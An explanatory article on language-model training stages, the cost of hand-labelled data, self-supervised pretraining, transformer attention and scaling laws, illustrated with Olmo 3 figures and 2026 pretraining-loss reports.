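# How language models are trained on unlabelled text, demonstrations and feedback

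## What are the stages of training, and what data does each need?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, predicts how a text continues. Developers usually train one in three stages. The model first learns to predict ordinary text, most of it from the web. It then learns to imitate example answers to requests. Finally, it produces its own answers, and the developers adjust it to produce more like those that people or automatic checks judge good.

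Text that people wrote for their own purposes already exists in huge amounts, but somebody has to write or judge each example answer. Developers therefore try to teach the model as much as they can from the raw text first and save the more expensive data for the end.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model can process text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. For example, "unlabelled" might become "un", "label" and "led". The tokenizer picks tokens from a fixed list, which often contains 100,000 or more.

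Given some text, the model outputs the probability of each token on that list coming next. After "The sky is", a model might give "blue" 40%, "clear" 10% and "falling" 1%, with the remaining 49% spread over all the other tokens. To write, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps.

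The parameters are the adjustable numbers the model uses to turn the input into those probabilities. Large models have billions of them. They start at random values, so an untrained model produces gibberish. Training changes them in a very long series of small steps.

The changes need a direction, and the loss provides it. The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

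loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

If the text continues with "blue", a model that gave "blue" a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92. The loss would be 0.11 at 90% and 4.6 at 1%, so confident mistakes produce a high loss.

In one training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text and averages the loss over the tokens in it. It then works out, for each parameter, how much a slightly larger value would raise or lower that average. This list of slopes is the gradient. Every parameter then moves a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

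new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each step. One step might raise the probability of "blue" from 40% to 40.1%. A large model needs hundreds of thousands of such steps.

### Labelled and unlabelled data

Calculating a loss requires a right answer. In supervised learning, a person provides that answer as a label. A label can be a category (this film review is positive), a grammatical tag (this word is a verb), a written example of a good reply, or a judgement that one reply is better than another.

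In self-supervised learning, the model predicts the next token in unlabelled text, and the token that actually comes next is the correct answer. A page of 1,000 tokens therefore yields about 1,000 predictions to check, without anyone having to label the text.

Older papers call this training "unsupervised", since no person has labelled the data. The word is a little misleading, because next-token prediction has a correct answer at every position, while a task such as grouping similar documents may have none. The term "self-supervised" makes that difference clear. In papers about pretraining language models, the two terms usually describe the same thing.

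### One request at each stage

Suppose that someone types "Explain why the sky is blue."

**Pretraining** trains a model to predict the token that follows a stretch of text. The correct token comes from the text itself, which was almost always written without a language model in mind. The result is a base model, which continues text. It may have learned the physics of light along with English grammar, but it has had no particular training to answer requests. Given a request for an explanation, it might continue with "Explain why sunsets are red. Explain why clouds are white.", because such requests often appear on school worksheets. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the base version of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as an exam paper would. A skilfully worded prompt can still get useful answers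 from a base model.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** The input is now a request, and the target is a complete response, called a demonstration, which a person or another model writes. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but developers usually compute it only on the response's tokens. After this training, the model answers, "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red light." This answer is correct but rather bare. CSET points out that the standard form of this training gives developers no way to train a model away from especially bad outputs.

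**Training on feedback.** In this stage, called reinforcement learning, the input is a request without an example answer to copy. The language model, now called the policy, generates several responses, and each receives a score called the reward. The score may come from a reward model, which predicts what human judges would prefer, or from an automatic check. Training then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

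For the question about the sky, judges might compare the bare answer with one that explains that sunlight is a mixture of colours, that air scatters the blue part most, and that blue light therefore reaches the eye from every direction. If most of them choose the fuller answer, and make similar choices on thousands of other requests, the model learns to write answers like it. The training signal contains only the judges' preferences, not their reasons, so an answer they liked for a bad reason would earn the same reward.

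### How much data one open model used

Most leading companies publish little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI in the United States released its Olmo 3 models with the data and code for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process. The figures below are for the 32-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

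| Stage | Amount | Data | Main source of the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | The original writers |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, run twice | Selected web text, maths, code, questions and answers, worked reasoning | Original writers and other models |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | Original writers and other models |
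| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | Requests with reasoning and an answer | Other models |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | A better and a worse response to each prompt | Two other models, one much larger |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Maths, coding, instruction-following and chat requests | Automatic checks and a model acting as judge |

Pretraining used far more data and computing than the other stages. It ran for roughly 656,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each, or about 5.5 trillion tokens in total. The fine-tuning examples came to about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of that total, and building the base model took over 90% of the computing.

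About 76% of the pretraining mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Academic PDFs made up 14% and code 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

The unlabelled text was filtered and sorted before training. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Small classifiers then sorted the remainder by topic and quality, so that the team could drop weak pages and repeat the best ones up to seven times. Those classifiers had learned from labelled examples, including topic labels produced by other language models. Labels therefore affect which pages the model sees in the first stage, though the target on each page is still the next token.

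#### The middle phase

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. In Olmo 3, over half of this text came from sources that the team classes as synthetic, many of which contain text that other models wrote or rewrote. The team ran midtraining twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models.

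The two runs together used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining, yet they raised the average score on a group of maths tests from 48.4 to 69.7. On tests where the model writes short answers to questions, the score rose only from 76.1 to 79.4. Some of the maths gain probably came from training on problems similar to those in the tests. Ettinger and colleagues had generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in one maths benchmark that was also among the tests. They did search the midtraining data for the test questions themselves and removed the matches.

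About 14% of the midtraining text consisted of instructions with responses, or of worked reasoning. In a trial on an earlier mix, including this material raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7, with the total number of tokens held constant. This material also makes the training stages less distinct. Even before supervised fine-tuning, a base model that has read billions of tokens of requests followed by answers will probably answer the question about the sky more often than GPT-3 would have.

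Long-context training then raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. Developers tend to leave this stage until late because training on long sequences takes a lot of compute. It also made the model worse at maths, where its average fell back to 61.4.

#### The later stages

The 2.25 million fine-tuning examples contain far fewer different requests, because a third of them come from a single collection of maths problems in which each problem appears up to 16 times with different worked solutions.

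Preference tuning is an extra step between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team used direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response in each pair, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. The team assumed the larger model would generally do better, so nobody judged the pairs individually. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7.

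Reinforcement learning involves much more text than the number of prompts suggests, because the model generates most of the material itself. Each step used eight responses to each of 128 prompts, so the original run of 750 steps used about 768,000 responses, averaging more than 10,000 tokens each. After the first release, the team resumed the run and extended it to 2,300 steps. The AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and the score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but the score on a test of general chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

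### Why the number of stages varies

Dividing training into three stages is a convention, and authors draw the lines in different places. Ettinger and colleagues count two major stages, base model training and post-training, each with three sub-stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the previous generation of the same model family, treats the specialised data as part of pretraining, in the final phase when the learning rate falls. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), combines mid-training and supervised fine-tuning in one exercise.

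The most likely source of confusion is a well-known 2022 diagram of OpenAI's method, which also has three steps. CSET's caption explains that supervised fine-tuning is step one and reinforcement learning from human feedback is steps two and three. The diagram treats training the reward model as a separate step and leaves out pretraining. Readers who see that a model went through three stages may therefore need to check which three the author means.

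Developers can also skip stages or start training one model from a partly trained version of another. The Olmo 3 version for everyday chat answers without writing out its reasoning first, but its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned reasoning model. This gave better results than leaving out the reasoning fine-tuning. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Its mathematics training used 13,314 problems, and its competition scores rose sharply within the first few hundred steps.

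## Why is hand-labelled text scarce and expensive?

Before pretraining became standard, researchers who wanted a program to analyse language usually had to pay people to label text. They kept good records of how long the labelling took.

### Labelling grammar: the Penn Treebank

Between 1989 and 1992, a team at the University of Pennsylvania labelled the grammar of more than 4.5 million words of American English. The text included news stories, book chapters, computer manuals and government bulletins on canning vegetables. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) describe the project in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*.

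The annotators (the people who added the labels) tagged every word with its part of speech. They had 36 tags for words and 12 more for punctuation and symbols. For over half of the text, they also put brackets around phrases to show how each sentence fits together.

A program first tagged and bracketed the text, and annotators corrected its work. In one news story, managers in Mexico "always buck up nervous newcomers". The program tagged "up" as a preposition, and an annotator changed it to a particle, a small word that belongs to the verb. The same sentence contains the phrase "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago". To bracket it, the annotator had to decide whether "blown ashore" describes the warriors or the boatload. Both readings mean the same thing, so the annotator chose the warriors and marked the boatload as another possibility.

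New annotators learned tagging in just under a month, at 15 hours a week, and then tagged more than 3,000 words an hour. Bracketing was much harder. After six weeks, annotators were correcting the program's full output at only about 475 words an hour. The team therefore simplified the labels. For example, annotators no longer had to separate the phrases that a verb requires from optional ones, a distinction they could not make consistently. With simpler labels and three or four months of practice, annotators worked at speeds from about 750 to well over 1,000 words an hour.

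By November 1992 the corpus had 4,885,798 words and punctuation marks with tags, and 2,881,188 with brackets. At the same speeds, a trillion words would take:

- Tags: 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 3,000 = about 333 million hours
- Brackets: 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 750 = about 1.3 billion hours

Together that is over 800,000 years of full-time work for a trillion words, at 2,000 hours a year, and Olmo 3's pretraining text was several times longer. The estimate assumes that people are correcting a program's first draft. Marcus and colleagues found that tagging from scratch took 44 minutes per 1,000 words, while correcting took 20. A training method that depends on labels like these can use only a tiny fraction of the text that exists.

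### Cheaper labels from crowds

Crowdsourcing made some labels far cheaper. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether its workers could replace experts on five language tasks. These included rating the emotions in headlines, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and picking the right meaning of "president" in a paragraph. They collected 21,690 labels for $25.82, or about 840 per dollar.

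A single worker was usually less reliable than an expert, so the team collected ten answers to every question and combined them. On the headlines, the average of four workers agreed with the experts about as well as one expert did. Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, but ten were not enough on fear. For the word "president", the majority answer differed from the expert label in only one of 177 cases, and in that case the expert label was wrong.

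Some workers were careless, so it helps to give their votes less weight. Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's accuracy from questions that experts had already answered. In the simplest form of their method, the weight of a vote on a yes/no question is:

weight = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses at random gets zero. The team used a fuller version that also allowed for each worker's bias towards one answer. It raised accuracy on the sentence task by an average of 4 percentage points, but it needs some expert labels to start from.

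These tasks were much simpler than bracketing. Snow and colleagues chose ones they thought non-experts could learn easily, and accepted only multiple-choice answers or numbers. For a task about the order of events, they cut an existing list of fourteen relations to two, "before" and "after".

Later projects asked crowds to write text as well as label it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes SNLI, a dataset for training programs to tell whether one sentence follows from another. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, labelled "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Bowman and colleagues do not give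 a rate of pay in their account of the collection.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. Only workers in the United States or Canada with a record of at least 1,000 tasks could take part. They earned $9 an hour, and the instructions suggested spending four minutes on each paragraph. At that pace, the 23,215 paragraphs would take about 1,550 hours and cost about $14,000 in wages, or roughly 13 cents for each of the 107,785 questions.

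### What pushes up the cost

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent survey in which 94% of practitioners called labelling a limiting factor. Even at 13 cents a question, labelling has several costs beyond the price of each label.

Labels for one task are often of little use for another. A program can learn to spot contradictions from the SNLI dataset, but the dataset contains no questions and answers. Even a single kind of task can lead to many datasets. The survey *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021) covers 60, of which researchers built 37 with crowdworkers.

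The same thing happens when a familiar task moves to a new subject. Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (*IntLawNER*, 2026) wanted to train programs to find references to treaties, resolutions and court decisions in international law. Labelled datasets already existed for German, Indian, Greek and Turkish law, but the sets of labels they reviewed had no category for treaties. They reused three categories, added four and labelled 2,987 sentences.

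Some labels require specialist knowledge. In international law, for example, a document with "declaration" in its title may be a binding treaty or have no legal force, and an annotator has to know which. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), many systems for medical coding and for sorting legal cases still depend on large datasets labelled by experts. Anyone building such a dataset has to compete for the time of experts who already have other work.

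One person's labels are often not reliable enough, so more than one person may need to check the same text. Marcus and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the Treebank's tags were wrong. The error rate was well under 1% where two annotators had corrected the same text and the team had settled their differences, but this took at least twice the work.

Test questions need particular care, because errors in them distort every later comparison between programs. For SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the text does not answer, paid workers gave an average of 4.8 answers to each development and test question. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) reports pay of $10.50 an hour, with one minute allowed per answer. The answers therefore cost about 84 cents per question, over six times what it cost to write a question for the original SQuAD.

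Adding more workers helps less when the question has no clear answer. Four more workers labelled about a tenth of the SNLI pairs, and all five workers agreed on only 58% of these pairs. No label got three votes for 2% of them.

Hakimi and colleagues asked six German speakers whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.43 in the main round. They agreed more often on whether a comment was about immigration than on whether it was hostile. A majority vote gives a disputed comment a label, but people may still reasonably disagree about it.

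A high agreement score can also be misleading. In the international law project, a language model drafted the labels and a person corrected them. Their agreement was 0.964, but this covered only cases where both had marked exactly the same words, so it left out references that the model missed or cut off in the wrong place. Skura and colleagues also calculated F1, a score that penalises both missed and false references and has a maximum of 1. The model's average F1 across the seven categories was 0.753.

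**Changing instructions.** Annotators keep meeting cases that nobody planned for, so their instructions change, and any change can make earlier labels inconsistent with later ones. Bowman and colleagues added to their help page throughout the collection of SNLI. Hakimi and colleagues began with a single question about hostility, but agreement in the trial was just 0.175, so they replaced the question with two, about the subject of the comment and how it portrayed immigrants. The Treebank's users soon wanted more detailed grammar, so its makers planned to go back over the corpus, partly by hand.

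SNLI, SQuAD and the Treebank are all in English. Hakimi and colleagues mention a shortage of qualified workers in many languages. Even for German, they recruited eight annotators and kept six. A crowdsourcing site may have no suitable workers at any price for a language with few speakers online.

### Clues that give the answer away

A larger budget does not help much if the data has an unnoticed fault. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI but showed it only the second sentence of each pair. This should have made it impossible to tell whether the second sentence followed from the first. The classifier was still right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, against 35%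 for the most common label.

Workers created the clues by taking shortcuts to write quickly. For a false caption, they often used a word such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a caption that might be true, they added a reason or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". True captions tended to be short and general, with "animal" in place of "dog", for example.

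The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example of a true caption for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a true caption. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts.

The artefacts made programs look better at the task than they were. One of the strongest programs of the time scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test but 72.7% on the pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got wrong.

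SNLI's extra judges had little chance of catching the problem, since an artefact does not make any particular label wrong. A sentence with "nobody" may really contradict the caption. But "nobody" appears with the "contradiction" label far too often, and a person who checks one pair at a time cannot see this pattern.

This problem is also hard to fix afterwards. If a developer deletes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word then appears only in the other two categories and becomes a clue to those instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest changing the workers' instructions or training, or using a program to flag overused tricks while they are still writing.

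Other datasets had the same weakness. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites tests on ten datasets of this type, in which programs given only the second sentence did better on six than always guessing the most common label would. Replacing crowd workers with a language model does not necessarily help. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in sentences that language models wrote.

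### When labelling is the cheapest option

For a narrow task that rarely changes, hand-labelling can still be the cheapest approach. A company that sorts millions of messages into the same five folders may need to buy labels only once. It can use them to fine-tune a small model, which costs far less to run than a large general one. The small models in the studies below, such as Google's BERT from 2018, are already pretrained, so they need fewer labels.

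In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found that small models needed only about 100 labels on average to match general ones across eight tasks. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers 8.3 cents per label, so 100 labels would cost about $8.

The number of labels needed varied widely around this average, however. Beating a general model that worked from instructions alone took 40 labels for sorting news stories into four topics, but 4,250 for answering yes/no questions about a passage. The study's general models included GPT-4o mini and a small version of Llama 3, which are now well out of date.

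*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared small fine-tuned models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both were much stronger than most of the models in the earlier study. The scores are F1 averaged over the categories, with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Labels for fine-tuning | Best small model | Best large model |
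|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Short phrases: positive or negative | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News stories: 4 topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopaedia entries: 14 types | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

On the news task, a million requests cost $6 to $10 with the small models and $276 to $1,272 with the large ones. Valdes Gonzalez does not count the cost of labelling. At 8.3 cents each, 120,000 labels would cost about $10,000. A company would then have to sort 8 million to 38 million stories before the small model saved money, depending on the large model it would otherwise use. If a few hundred labels were enough, the company would break even far sooner.

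The case for hand-labelling is weaker when a project starts with no labels. *LELA* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to match names in a text with entries in a reference list. On Star Trek material, a fine-tuned model needed more than 400 labelled names to perform as well as the best version of LELA, which used no labelled Star Trek names.

General models can also outperform models fine-tuned on the finished labels. On the international law task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.873 with five examples in its prompt, while the best fine-tuned model scored 0.849 after training on roughly 2,100 labelled sentences. The gap is small, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored only 0.842. Opus 4.6 probably had an advantage because it had drafted the dataset's labels, and the human check left 90% of them unchanged. Without the five examples, which Skura and colleagues picked by hand to show difficult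 distinctions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.793.

Hakimi and colleagues kept the small classifiers but got most of their labels from GPT-5.2, which labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on the larger, machine-labelled set did better, but only when GPT-5.2 had answered the same two questions as the human annotators. To compare the classifiers, the team still needed 1,200 comments that several people had labelled.

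## How does a model learn from text that nobody has labelled?

Developers don't have to pay for labels in pretraining because the next token in ordinary text serves as the right answer. They still have to gather and clean the text.

### Preparing the text

Most of the raw material is web pages, with books, scientific papers and computer code added. A web page comes with menus, adverts and cookie notices, so software first picks out the main text. It then filters the documents and removes duplicates. For Olmo 3, filtering and removing duplicates left about 4% of the original web documents.

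Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near copies, such as the same news story under two headlines, takes a method such as MinHash. The software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, turns each run into a number with a fixed formula, and keeps only the lowest number. It repeats this with, for example, 100 different formulas. If two documents have the same lowest number for 80 of the 100 formulas, then about 80% of the distinct runs found in either document appear in both, and the software can delete one of the documents.

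Duplicates in the training text waste computing and make a model more likely to repeat that text word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced less of it, and attacks that try to extract private information from a model worked less well. Larger models memorise more, and some memorisation remains after deduplication because a model can also piece a passage together from texts that only partly overlap.

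Developers also have to choose how much of each kind of text to use. Training a large model on every possible mixture would cost far too much, so they train small ones and extrapolate. One formula that Gan and colleagues describe predicts the loss on a given kind of text, such as news:

loss = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … )

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the shares of web pages, code and other sources in the training mix. The values of c, k and each t come from the small runs. A negative t for code would mean that code helps the model predict news. But the shares must add up to 1, so a larger share of code means a smaller combined share for the other sources.

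The tokenizer's list of tokens also comes from the text. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the list reaches the planned size. It might join "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". Software then splits all the documents into tokens, puts a marker at the end of each document, and cuts the result into passages of a fixed length.

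### Predicting the next token

Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The vertical bar means "given". Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the same objective more compactly as the sum over all positions t of log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where x₍<ₜ₎ means all the tokens before position t. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of that probability. Reversing the sign of the sum and dividing by the number of tokens gives the average loss.

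Suppose a passage reads "The librarian checked the label and put the book back on the shelf." Early in training, the model might give "shelf" a probability of 0.05. The loss for that token is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the probability later rises to 0.60, the loss falls to about 0.51 nats.

The model first gives every token on its list a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into these probabilities, which add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus 1. For any other token's score, the slope is that token's probability. With "shelf" at 0.05 and "table" at 0.30, the slopes are −0.95 and 0.30, so the update pushes the score for "shelf" up strongly and the score for "table" down less strongly. Once "shelf" reaches 0.60, its slope is only −0.40, so tokens that the model already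 predicts well change the model less.

An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from these slopes to find the slope for every parameter. The software then adjusts the parameters as described earlier and loads the next batch.

Hundreds of nouns could follow "on the", but the earlier words "librarian" and "book" make "shelf" much more likely. The loss therefore falls when the model uses those words to predict the end of the sentence. Grammar also helps, because a verb is very unlikely to follow "on the".

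### How a transformer uses earlier words

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. It also includes information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, each with two main parts.

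The first part, attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information that would be useful at one position, the key represents what another position has to offer, and the value is what gets passed along. To see how relevant one token is to another, the layer compares the query with the key:

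score = (query · key) ÷ √d

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and d is how many numbers the key contains. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results.

In the earlier example, "The sky is", the scores at "is" might be 0 for "The", 2 for "sky" and 1 for "is" itself. Softmax would turn them into weights of 9%, 67% and 24%, so most of the information reaching that position would come from "sky". A layer usually does this many times in parallel, each time with a different set of learned tables. One set might give the most weight to the subject of a sentence, and another to punctuation.

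The layer's second part is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position to score every token that could come next.

During training, each position can use only itself and the positions before it, since otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. This restriction also makes training fast, because the full text is already available and the hardware can calculate the predictions for a passage of 8,192 tokens at once. Generating text is slower because the model needs each new token before it can predict the next one.

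### Filling in missing words

To train Google's BERT model, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) hid the tokens at some positions in unlabelled text and had the model recover them from the words on both sides. Training maximises the sum of log P(original token | altered text) over those positions.

The software chose 15% of the tokens at random. It replaced 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. Ordinary text does not contain the marker, so a model that had learned to predict tokens only at markers might do badly on it. The random and unchanged tokens were meant to reduce this problem.

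Using the words on both sides of a gap helps a model analyse a finished sentence. In "The ___ barked at the postman", the best clue, "barked", comes after the gap. A next-token model has to predict the missing word from "The" alone, though it can use "barked" to predict the words that follow. BERT and similar models, which use both sides, became popular for classifying texts and finding names in them.

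But in one pass over a page of 1,000 tokens, BERT gets about 150 targets, compared with about 1,000 for next-token prediction. A next-token model can also write text by repeating its training task, while BERT has no equally natural way to produce a long answer.

### How much signal is in raw text

Information theory gives a rough way to compare tokens with hand-made labels. An answer with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information, so less likely answers carry more. To someone who thinks SNLI's three labels are equally likely, the right one carries log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. No three-way label can average more than this. All 570,152 labels in the dataset therefore carry at most about 900,000 bits, which would fit in a 113-kilobyte file.

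A token can carry much more information than a label because there are so many possible tokens. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens receives 16.6 bits from each one. A trained model with an average loss of 2 nats still receives 2.9 bits per token. At that rate, about 313,000 tokens, or two to three novels, carry as many bits as all of SNLI's labels. Olmo 3's pretraining text was more than 17 million times longer than that.

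These totals exaggerate the advantage of raw text for any particular task. Many of the bits record things such as a stranger's phone number or the price of a used car, which are hard to predict and of little use elsewhere. An entailment label is directly relevant to entailment, so it may help more with that task than a page of unrelated text. The labels also came with sentences that the workers wrote, which contain information too. Still, raw text has so many more bits that a model can learn a great deal from pretraining even if most of them are useless.

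### How the loss falls with scale

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and found that the loss followed simple curves. Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the computing used, measured in arithmetic operations:

- loss is proportional to N^−0.076
- loss is proportional to D^−0.095
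- loss is proportional to C^−0.050

Each rule applies when the other resources are not limiting the model, and the rule for C also assumes a sensible choice of model size. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. Using ten times as much computing lowers it by about 11%, and another tenfold increase lowers it by about 11% again. These returns are small but predictable, so developers could use small runs to estimate how well a large one would perform.

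Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that combines model size and data:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited data.

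Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times the computing should use about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They thought the earlier study had underestimated the value of more data partly because it had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

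To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla and compared it with Gopher, an earlier and larger model from the same company, DeepMind.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations | Loss predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better on most of the tests despite having a quarter of the parameters. Developers now often go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run after training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 170 tokens per parameter. The supply of good text limits how high this ratio can go.

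### Pretraining loss in 2026

For several years the leading companies kept their pretraining losses private. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. The two are equivalent because a token takes fewer bits to store when the model gives it a higher probability. The word "shelf" would need about 4.3 bits at a probability of 0.05 but only 0.74 bits at 0.60.

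OpenAI reports "log-perplexity" on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the same average loss as in training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss, so a loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, the same uncertainty as a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a summary of the post by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values are lower than those in the Chinchilla formula partly because code is more predictable than most prose, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

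The improvement has been very uneven. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Under the older scaling laws, each further reduction should be harder than the last.

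Bigger training runs are unlikely to explain all of this. If the 2020 rule for computing applied to OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much computing with the same methods. This estimate is rough, because the rule came from much smaller models and a different kind of text. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing, which would help to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Better methods have mattered a lot at Anthropic, at least, whose chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

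The held-out dataset behind OpenAI's curve is small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make, so the average loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. The blog's author doubts this, and so large a change probably reflects real progress, but the figure of 7.1 is less exact than it looks.

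Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December. It also falls over time, although the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because loss depends on the test data and the tokenizer.

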